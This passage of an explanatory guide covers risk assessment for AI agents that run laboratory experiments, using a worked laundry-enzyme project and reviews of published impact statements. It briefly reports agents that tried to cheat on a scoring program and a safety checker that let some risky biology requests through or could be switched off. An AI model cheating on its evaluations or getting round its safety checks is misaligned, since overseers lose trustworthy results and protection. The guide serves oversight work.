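Suppose the university's safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a serious flaw would bring a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 million. For the project to pass, the chance of a catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be below about 1 in 56,000, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

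Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't unfair to the university. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss the safety case for an American particle collider, which used an argument of about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of one kind of disaster was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Two researchers found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

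When the stated probability is one in a billion, greater uncertainty is a reason to raise the risk estimate, because the true figure could be much higher but only very slightly lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist who put the probability of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, since the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

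Estimates of biological risk vary enormously. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which suggests a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in US research on potential pandemic pathogens causes a global pandemic. The upper figure is 50 times the lower one. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid (2016) describes a far wider disagreement over the same data. One estimate was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year, and another was one pandemic in 33 billion years. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a common limit on biological risk for AI companies, but concluded that there was too little evidence to set a number.

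Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two chances cancel out. The university should therefore ask whether there is a plausible route from its project to a catastrophe. Such a route exists if the agents can order any DNA, but it is hard to describe one if the robot holds only variants of a laundry enzyme and ordinary reagents, and nobody can add to them through the system.

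An agent might still break into the cloud laboratory's computers and reach another customer's materials, so an assessor who treats the remaining chance as negligible is making a judgement and should say so.

### Four decision rules

Under the expected value rule, a committee weights every outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Because the rule counts benefits, the committee can't look responsible simply by refusing proposals. The probabilities will be rough, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that this is unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

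The rule works well for false findings and breaches, but not for the catastrophe. If the agents add 1 in 100 million to its chance, the project comes out $80,000 ahead; if they add 2 in 100 million, it loses $20,000, and no expert could tell those probabilities apart. Anyone can also block a project by describing a big enough disaster, a problem known as "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses this objection for AI in general, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but they are tiny for a laundry enzyme.

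A severity-by-likelihood matrix ranks each risk on two scales, so it needs no exact numbers. Vei and colleagues note that researchers in fields such as cyber risk have used ranks to set reproducible priorities when data were scarce. A matrix also fits on one page, and people without statistical training can challenge its rankings.

The university might use three ranks for likelihood (under 1%, 1% to 50%, and above 50%) and four for severity (under $1,000, up to $1 million, up to $100 billion, and above $100 billion). The $100 billion boundary comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. Its pilot test showed that $10 billion was too low a threshold for "catastrophic" losses, and research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. Many organisations then multiply the two ranks.

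| Risk | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaught breach | 3 × 2 | 6 | Up to $12,000 |
| False finding | 2 × 2 | 4 | $18,000 |
| Catastrophe, if the chance is one in a million | 1 × 4 | 4 | $10 million |
| Catastrophe, if the chance is one in a trillion | 1 × 4 | 4 | $10 |

Breaches get the highest score and the second-lowest expected loss. The two versions of the catastrophe get the same score, although one expected loss is a million times the other. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a matrix reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards. A matrix also leaves out benefits, so it can help a committee decide what to discuss first but not whether to go ahead.

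A precautionary limit caps a risk regardless of the benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear regulators, who treat a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these thresholds, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Many industries have a similar middle zone.

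Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a team to accept whatever risk it later finds. Caution also makes sense when the possible harm is much greater than the benefit. *A Plea for Caution*, written in 2012 about laboratory-bred flu viruses, weighs a limited benefit against enormous possible harm and recommends confining the work to a few high-security laboratories.

However, applying a probability limit requires estimating the probability, and a team that knows the limit has a reason to estimate low. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues would let such limits inform decisions about AI but not determine them. Copying a limit from another industry doesn't help much, because the yearly probability that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. If the university demanded proof that the chance of a catastrophe was below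 1.8 in 100 million, no project would pass, including one that might prevent a catastrophe.

A fixed exclusion forbids an action outright, as the US policy does with dangerous gain-of-function research. The university could forbid its agents from ordering DNA. Nobody would have to estimate a probability, and an outsider could check compliance by looking at the agents' accounts. Researchers also couldn't reopen the question halfway through the project by arguing that the risk is low.

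However, an exclusion also blocks harmless actions, since nearly every DNA order for this project would be for another laundry enzyme. People may also assume that anything not on the list is allowed. Selgelid prefers to place studies on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable, using eight considerations that include the importance of the question and how manageable the risks are. This suits a funder comparing proposals, but the software that controls a purchasing account must either approve or reject each order.

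The university can combine rules, using exclusions to block routes to a catastrophe, setting limits on things it can count, such as breaches, and choosing among the remaining options by expected value.

### Comparing the alternatives

A positive expected value isn't enough if a safer option would do as well. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* applies a test from the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles for experiments on people. The test requires that the benefits offset the risks and that no safer method could achieve the same benefits.

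The enzyme team has asked for a DNA-ordering tool so its agents can add new variants during the project. The university should compare that proposal with versions of the project that have fewer tools, less autonomy or no agents.

| Option | Rise in chance of success | Cost | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents with a DNA-ordering tool | 16 points | $125,000 | $195,000 |
| Five agents without the tool | 15 points | $120,000 | $180,000 |
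| Agents that only suggest batches, which a scientist sets up | 12 points | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| An ordinary optimisation program | 10 points | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| No system | 0 points | $0 | $0 |

The DNA-ordering tool adds $15,000 in expected benefit, but if a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, an added chance of just 1.5 in a billion cancels that gain. The tool creates a route from a laundry project to dangerous DNA, and nobody could show that the added chance is that small. The university can't measure the total risk with or without the tool, but it can tell that the tool increases the risk and that leaving it out costs only $15,000.

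Reducing the agents' autonomy is a worse option here. Having a scientist set up every batch would prevent most breaches, but breaches cost only $12,000 to begin with, and the change would lower the net benefit by $100,000. Reducing autonomy would probably be the better choice if the agents were handling live viruses.

The ordinary optimisation program is the strongest alternative. It can't leave its authorised scope, and its expected benefit is only $60,000 lower. A university that distrusts its own estimates could reasonably choose it.

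### Who takes the risk and who gains

Because expected value adds up everyone's gains and losses, a project can score well even if one group profits and another gets hurt. Selgelid counts it against a study if the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody compensates them for harm.

In the enzyme project, the university receives the $2 million and the cloud laboratory collects its fees. The detergent company could gain a better product, but it would also waste $50,000 on each false finding. The technicians who work beside the robot bear a small risk of injury and get nothing extra if the enzyme succeeds. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people who have never heard of the project and would gain only a slightly better detergent from it.

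The university can correct some of this. If it promises to repay the company for false findings, the expected cost is the $18,000 already in the budget. It can pay for the technicians' safety training and ask which robot movements worry them. It can't compensate the public for a catastrophe, which is another reason to exclude the DNA-ordering tool instead of weighing $15,000 for the university against a danger to everyone else.

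The purpose of the research matters too. If the enzyme treated a fatal disease in newborns, the same remaining risk would be easier to justify, partly because more of the benefit would go to people outside the university.

### The written decision

The written decision should fit on one page, so that people who haven't read the calculations know what the agents may do. For the enzyme project, it might read as follows.

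> The university approves the first 200 batches, using five agents without a DNA-ordering tool, and will decide on the other 1,800 after reviewing the results. This approval expires in six months and depends on five conditions. First, the robot holds only the 40 enzyme variants and the reagents on the attached list, and the agents cannot order or receive any other biological material. Second, the project's biochemist approves each batch that the agents choose before it runs, and the laboratory suspends the agents if a breach gets past her. Third, an outside laboratory repeats every promising result with its own enzyme stock before the detergent company sees it. Fourth, the agents choose 100 batches and an ordinary optimisation program chooses the other 100, and the outside laboratory compares the best enzymes from each without knowing which is which. Fifth, the university repays the detergent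 company up to $50,000 for work wasted on each false finding. The vice-president for research accepts the remaining risk, which for all 2,000 batches is up to two uncaught breaches on average, about a 30% chance of at least one false finding, and a chance of catastrophe that the university considers negligible but cannot measure.

The university should include the strongest objection to its decision in the written record, along with its reply. The biosafety officer might argue that the ordinary program is good enough for a laundry enzyme. The university can reply that, under the fourth condition, it will test that claim before committing to the other 1,800 batches.

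Each condition also needs a named person who is accountable for it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a matrix for recording who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life. They tried their process on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool, so the process's value in a laboratory is untested.

### What would reverse the decision

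A sensitivity analysis tests which conclusions still hold when the assumptions change. Anterola and colleagues do this with an illustrative estimate of the yearly harm from cyberattacks if a company gives the public access to a highly capable model. Their estimate falls from about $68 billion to $31 billion if better defences prevent 75% of the damage from commonplace attacks. That is still far above their $1 billion reference point, so their conclusion about public access holds. Their verdict on access for vetted customers is much less robust because it depends on guesses about how well the vetting works.

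The next table changes one assumption at a time for the enzyme project to show when using no system, or using the ordinary program, would become better than using the agents.

| Assumption | Value used | No system is better if | The ordinary program is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in chance of success from the agents | 15 points | Below 6 points | Below 12 points |
| Gain from success | $2 million | Below $800,000 | Below $800,000 |
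| Cost of using the agents | $120,000 | Above $300,000 | Above $180,000 |
| Cost of each uncaught breach | $6,000 | Above $96,000 | Above $36,000 |
| Added chance of a catastrophe | Negligible | Above 1.8 in 100 million | Above 0.6 in 100 million |

If the gain falls below $800,000, neither the agents nor the program pays for itself, so the university should use no system.

Most of the ordinary assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the decision to use a system rather than none. For example, an uncaught breach would have to cost 16 times as much as the university assumed before using no system became the better choice. The choice between the agents and the ordinary program is much closer. It reverses if the agents raise the chance of success by 11 percentage points instead of 15.

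The first 200 batches can show whether the agents find better enzymes than the program does, but they can't measure that rise directly because they won't show how often such projects succeed. If the outside laboratory finds no difference between the two sets, the university should let the program choose the other 1,800 batches.

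## Judging a finished assessment

The enzyme project's assessment changed the project. The team didn't get the DNA-ordering tool it asked for, and it has to compare its agents with an ordinary program before it can run the last 1,800 batches. Another assessment with the same headings and page count might have changed nothing. A funder, journal editor or committee member who reviews a finished assessment has to work out whether it changed the project, often from the document alone.

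### Whether assessments change what teams build

The most encouraging evidence comes from Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must describe their project's risks to society and what they will do about them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement, and the institute releases the money only after the review is over.

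Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that the panel read 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The lead researchers of 23 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Because so few answered, the 95% interval is wide, from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford CASBS's *Ethics Society Review*. If the review influenced none of the 12 who didn't reply, the share across all 35 small projects is about 38%.

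These are researchers' own reports, and nobody measured their attitudes beforehand. A few said they had applied partly because of the review, so they may have cared about ethics more than most. The people who designed the review also ran the study, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews.

"Influenced" also covers very different things. The panel worried that schools would use one team's AI tutors to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher and to testing them with diverse groups of students. Another team was building a sensor that detects stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After some discussion, the team promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper. The panel accepted both responses, although the first changes the product and the second mostly changes the papers.

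An assessment required after the work is finished has less chance of changing it. In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS told researchers to submit a broader impact statement with each paper, by which point the research was done. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) compiled and analysed all 1,898 of the final statements to see how researchers' engagement varied by subject and employer. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined a sample of 300 for features such as how specific and how certain the predicted consequences were. Both audits looked at what researchers wrote, so they can't show whether anybody built something differently as a result.

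The statements may have affected which papers the conference accepted. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* says it is plausible that the statements helped flag papers for ethics review, but notes that the conference published little about rejections on ethical grounds.

Canada legally requires federal departments that automate decisions to conduct impact assessments. Since 2023, they have also had to publish the completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment and its peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Systems already in use had until June 24, 2026, to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). Publication lets outsiders check whether an assessment exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the assessment changed anything.

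The closest recent evaluation covers a different Canadian document, the public register of federal AI systems that the government released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that departments use 86% of the systems internally. The entries describe what the software can do, but tend to leave out the judgement and training staff need to use it and how staff handle uncertain results. The study covers the register's wording, so it can't show how many departments completed an assessment or changed a system because of one.

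The most discouraging evidence comes from *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of responsible AI (RAI) at a technology organisation. Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions there, and interviewed staff. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team, but its data scientists mostly ignored them. One data scientist filled in the part of a template that helped her trace her data and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team completed its templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied.

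Nahar and colleagues then tested a remedy on 29 practitioners. Some read generic accounts of AI harms, while others read surprising, severe stories about the kind of system they were building. The second group spent ten times as long identifying harms and added five times as many new categories of harm. The stories had a large effect on attention, but the experiment ended before anyone had to change a product. The lung team could try something similar by opening its assessment meeting with a story about a clogged pipette that kept a good drug from reaching patients.

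None of these studies compared what teams built with and without an assessment, and none involved agents that run a laboratory. The Canadian rules cover administrative decisions, and the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed did ordinary data science. Still, it seems more than a coincidence that the best results came from an early review that held up funding, while optional templates went unread.

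A reviewer can therefore compare the date of the assessment's first draft with the date of the system's first real experiment. If the draft came later, the team probably wrote it as a formality. The reviewer should also ask for a list of what the team changed because of the assessment, such as a permission it removed or an experiment it dropped. An empty list doesn't prove that the assessment was a formality, because a team that expects to write one may design more carefully from the start. But that team should be able to name at least one design it considered and rejected.

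### What published statements leave out

Few laboratories publish a full assessment of their agents, but many papers about such systems include a short ethics or impact statement. Readers can learn from what these statements omit.

TinyScientist is a free software package whose agents propose an idea, run the experiment as code, write a paper and review it. AIM, from Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, manages ideas for agents that do computing research. The third statement in the table accompanies ABC-Bench, the test of agents' biological abilities, rather than a research system. That statement covers hazardous biology, which the other two barely discuss.

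| | TinyScientist | AIM | ABC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users or beneficiaries | Researchers and a "broader community" | None named | AI developers and policymakers |
| Harms | Misuse, unintended harm, AI papers that pass for human ones | Insecure code, cheating on the scoring program, unintended behaviour | Drawing attention to dangerous abilities |
| People who could be hurt | None named | None named | None named |
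| Safeguards | Safety and budget controls, watermarks, human oversight | Isolated computers, fixed scoring programs, an auditing agent, human review before serious use | Withholding one task's instructions |
| Decision | Release the software | Deploy none of the agents' solutions | Publish, because benefits outweigh risks |
| What would have stopped the work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

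*TINYSCIENTIST* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most confident statement of the three. It describes the release as making advanced research capabilities accessible to more people "while maintaining transparency and control". Nobody can guarantee that for free software, since users can probably delete the watermark or the safety checker.

The paper tests the checker, which many papers don't do. The checker blocked 18 of 20 risky biology requests at the first stage and flagged the other two with warnings later. Even if a warning counts as a success, a checker that misses about 14% of such requests could still succeed on all 20. The test included no harmless biology requests, so a checker that blocked all biology requests would have scored just as well.

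A reviewer would also find a problem with the grades that Yu and colleagues gave the papers TinyScientist wrote in response to the same kind of risky requests. Either those grades rest on the two requests that got past the first stage, or the researchers ran the system with the checker switched off, in which case anyone else can do the same. The paper's limitations section covers formatting errors and diagram quality but doesn't mention false findings.

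*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) is more modest, acknowledging that its safeguards can't eliminate all risks. Its auditing agent checks for trivial solutions, solutions to the wrong task, code that doesn't match the idea, and cheating on the scoring program. *AIM* reports that the agent substantially reduced mismatches between ideas and code. A laboratory that wanted to rely on the agent would need similar evidence that it reduces cheating, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a scoring program.

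The ABC-Bench statement is the only one that weighs benefits against risks. In it, Liu and colleagues reassure readers that their tasks test abilities "already documented in public literature", but they report in the results section that one task has no published protocol. Both claims may be true if the general idea is public and the details aren't. A reviewer should ask whether that is the case, because the case for publishing depends partly on the answer.

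These statements are a few paragraphs long, and their writers may have considered much more than they printed. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a larger audit, found similar gaps in 54 papers on another kind of AI, agents that break into computer systems. Every paper named a beneficiary, and 57% recognised that attackers could use the agent too, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. By contrast, 91% described safeguards for their own experiment, such as isolating the agent. Only four papers explicitly weighed the harms and stated a decision.

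Most of those papers appeared before the main security conferences tightened their ethics rules for 2026, so later ones may do better. The gap between 91% and 15% matters in a laboratory because a locked room and a spending limit protect the lung team while it works, but not against someone who downloads its agents later.

### Common faults and their signs

**Benefits stated as certain, harms as possible.** A sentence such as "The system will speed up the search for treatments, although errors may occasionally occur" uses "will" for the benefit, which has less evidence than the errors. A reviewer can swap the verbs to get "The system may speed up the search, and errors will occur." For the lung team, the swapped version is more accurate.

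Grant forms encourage this fault. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders ask about public benefit and societal needs, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. Stanford did ask directly about risks, but early applicants named them and then argued that they were unlikely, so the university had to add a second question about what the researchers would do about them.

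**Safeguards without tests.** "A scientist reviews all experiments" describes an intention. A useful assessment also reports how many experiments the scientist reviews each day, how long each review takes, and how many planted errors she caught. Safety filters, emergency stops and critic agents need test results too. If the assessment names eight safeguards but gives no test results, the reviewer should treat the risk as if there were no safeguards until the team supplies a result.

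**The assessment covers only harm to users.** In an assessment with this fault, the list of affected people matches the list of account holders. In Stanford's review, some researchers wrote only about risks to the participants in their studies, whom the university's ethics board already protected. The lung team would make the same mistake if it wrote a careful page about the scientist's workload and nothing about donors, later patients or the laboratory next door.

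**The assessment names nothing that would stop the project.** "The team will monitor risks and respond appropriately" allows any response, including none. A stopping condition needs an observation, a threshold and a person with the power to act. TinyScientist ends a run that exceeds its budget, which shows that teams can set exact limits, at least on their own spending.

A language model can easily write an assessment that avoids all four faults, so their absence is weaker evidence of a sound assessment than it used to be. The reviewer should pick two or three claims at random and ask for the records behind them. For example, if the assessment reports that the scientist caught 27 of 30 planted errors, the reviewer should be able to see a list of all 30.

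### Objections to relying on assessments

Teams that assess their own projects have a stake in the result, so the usual safeguard is independent review. Kim and colleagues propose that outsiders interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, and compare the answers with the system's data and test results. Because a team can still refuse to share important information, a laboratory could promise the outsiders full access under a confidentiality agreement and let them publicly report any refusal.

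The evidence for independent review is also thin. Kim and colleagues support their process with only two trials and interviews with six experts. They found early signs that it works, and they note that most existing ways of evaluating AI systems have no such evidence.

Reviewers can miss cases too. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) notes that ordinary peer reviewers may lack the skill or time to judge ethics, and describes a separate committee that reviews the papers they flag. Such a committee doesn't see dangerous papers that nobody flagged, but it could catch some of them by also reading a few unflagged papers chosen at random.

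Some harms and benefits become visible only after launch, whoever does the first review. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, argue that even projects advertised as "AI for good" are seldom evaluated for their actual effects. They propose that outside auditors examine the social, environmental and economic effects of a system already in use, mainly through interviews. For the lung team, an outside auditor could compare the promised number of good drug candidates with the actual number after a year.

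Many assessments suffer from false precision. A figure such as "a 2.37% risk of harm" looks like a measurement even if someone multiplied three guesses to get it. The reviewer can ask where each number came from and whether the decision would change if the number were ten times larger. Stanford's panel sensibly limits its use of numbers. Each member rates how concerning a proposal is from 1 to 5, and the ratings determine which proposals the panel discusses. Researchers receive the written comments but never see the score.

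Delay matters most when a review holds up every project for the sake of a few. Stanford limits delay by reviewing only proposals that have already passed scientific review, and 25 of the 35 small projects needed no second round. Michael Bernstein, one of the review's founders, expected complaints about red tape, according to Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, but everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again. Applicants who hope for another grant have a reason to answer favorably, and the most annoyed may not have answered. Still, the review has lasted, and Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of running it.

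Deciding how much to publish is the hardest of these problems for biology. An honest assessment of a dangerous system may explain how to misuse it, so publishing it in full could cause the harm that the assessment was meant to prevent. But a team that publishes nothing can hide a weak safeguard by citing biosecurity. In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues reached a workable compromise by publishing the results of their most sensitive task and withholding its instructions.

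A laboratory can do the same by publishing its decision, the conditions, the kinds of harm it considered and how well each safeguard performed in tests. It can withhold sequences, recipes and ways around the safeguards. The team shouldn't decide alone what to withhold, because it may mistake embarrassing information for dangerous information. An independent reviewer should read both the public and secret versions and state publicly whether anything in the secret one would change a reader's mind about the decision.

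### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with an hour can judge much of an assessment by asking the team seven questions. If the team can't answer the first, fourth or fifth, the reviewer should send the assessment back.

1. What did the team change because of this assessment, and when?
2. Does the description match the system that is running today, including every tool and permission?
3. Who could be hurt without ever using the system, and has anyone spoken to them or to someone who can represent them?
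4. How did the team test each safeguard that the decision depends on, and how often did it fail?
5. What observation would stop the project, who would notice it, and can that person stop the system without asking permission?
6. Would the benefits still look convincing if the team had to support them with the same evidence as the harms?
7. Has someone with no stake in the project read the full version, and what did that person disagree with?
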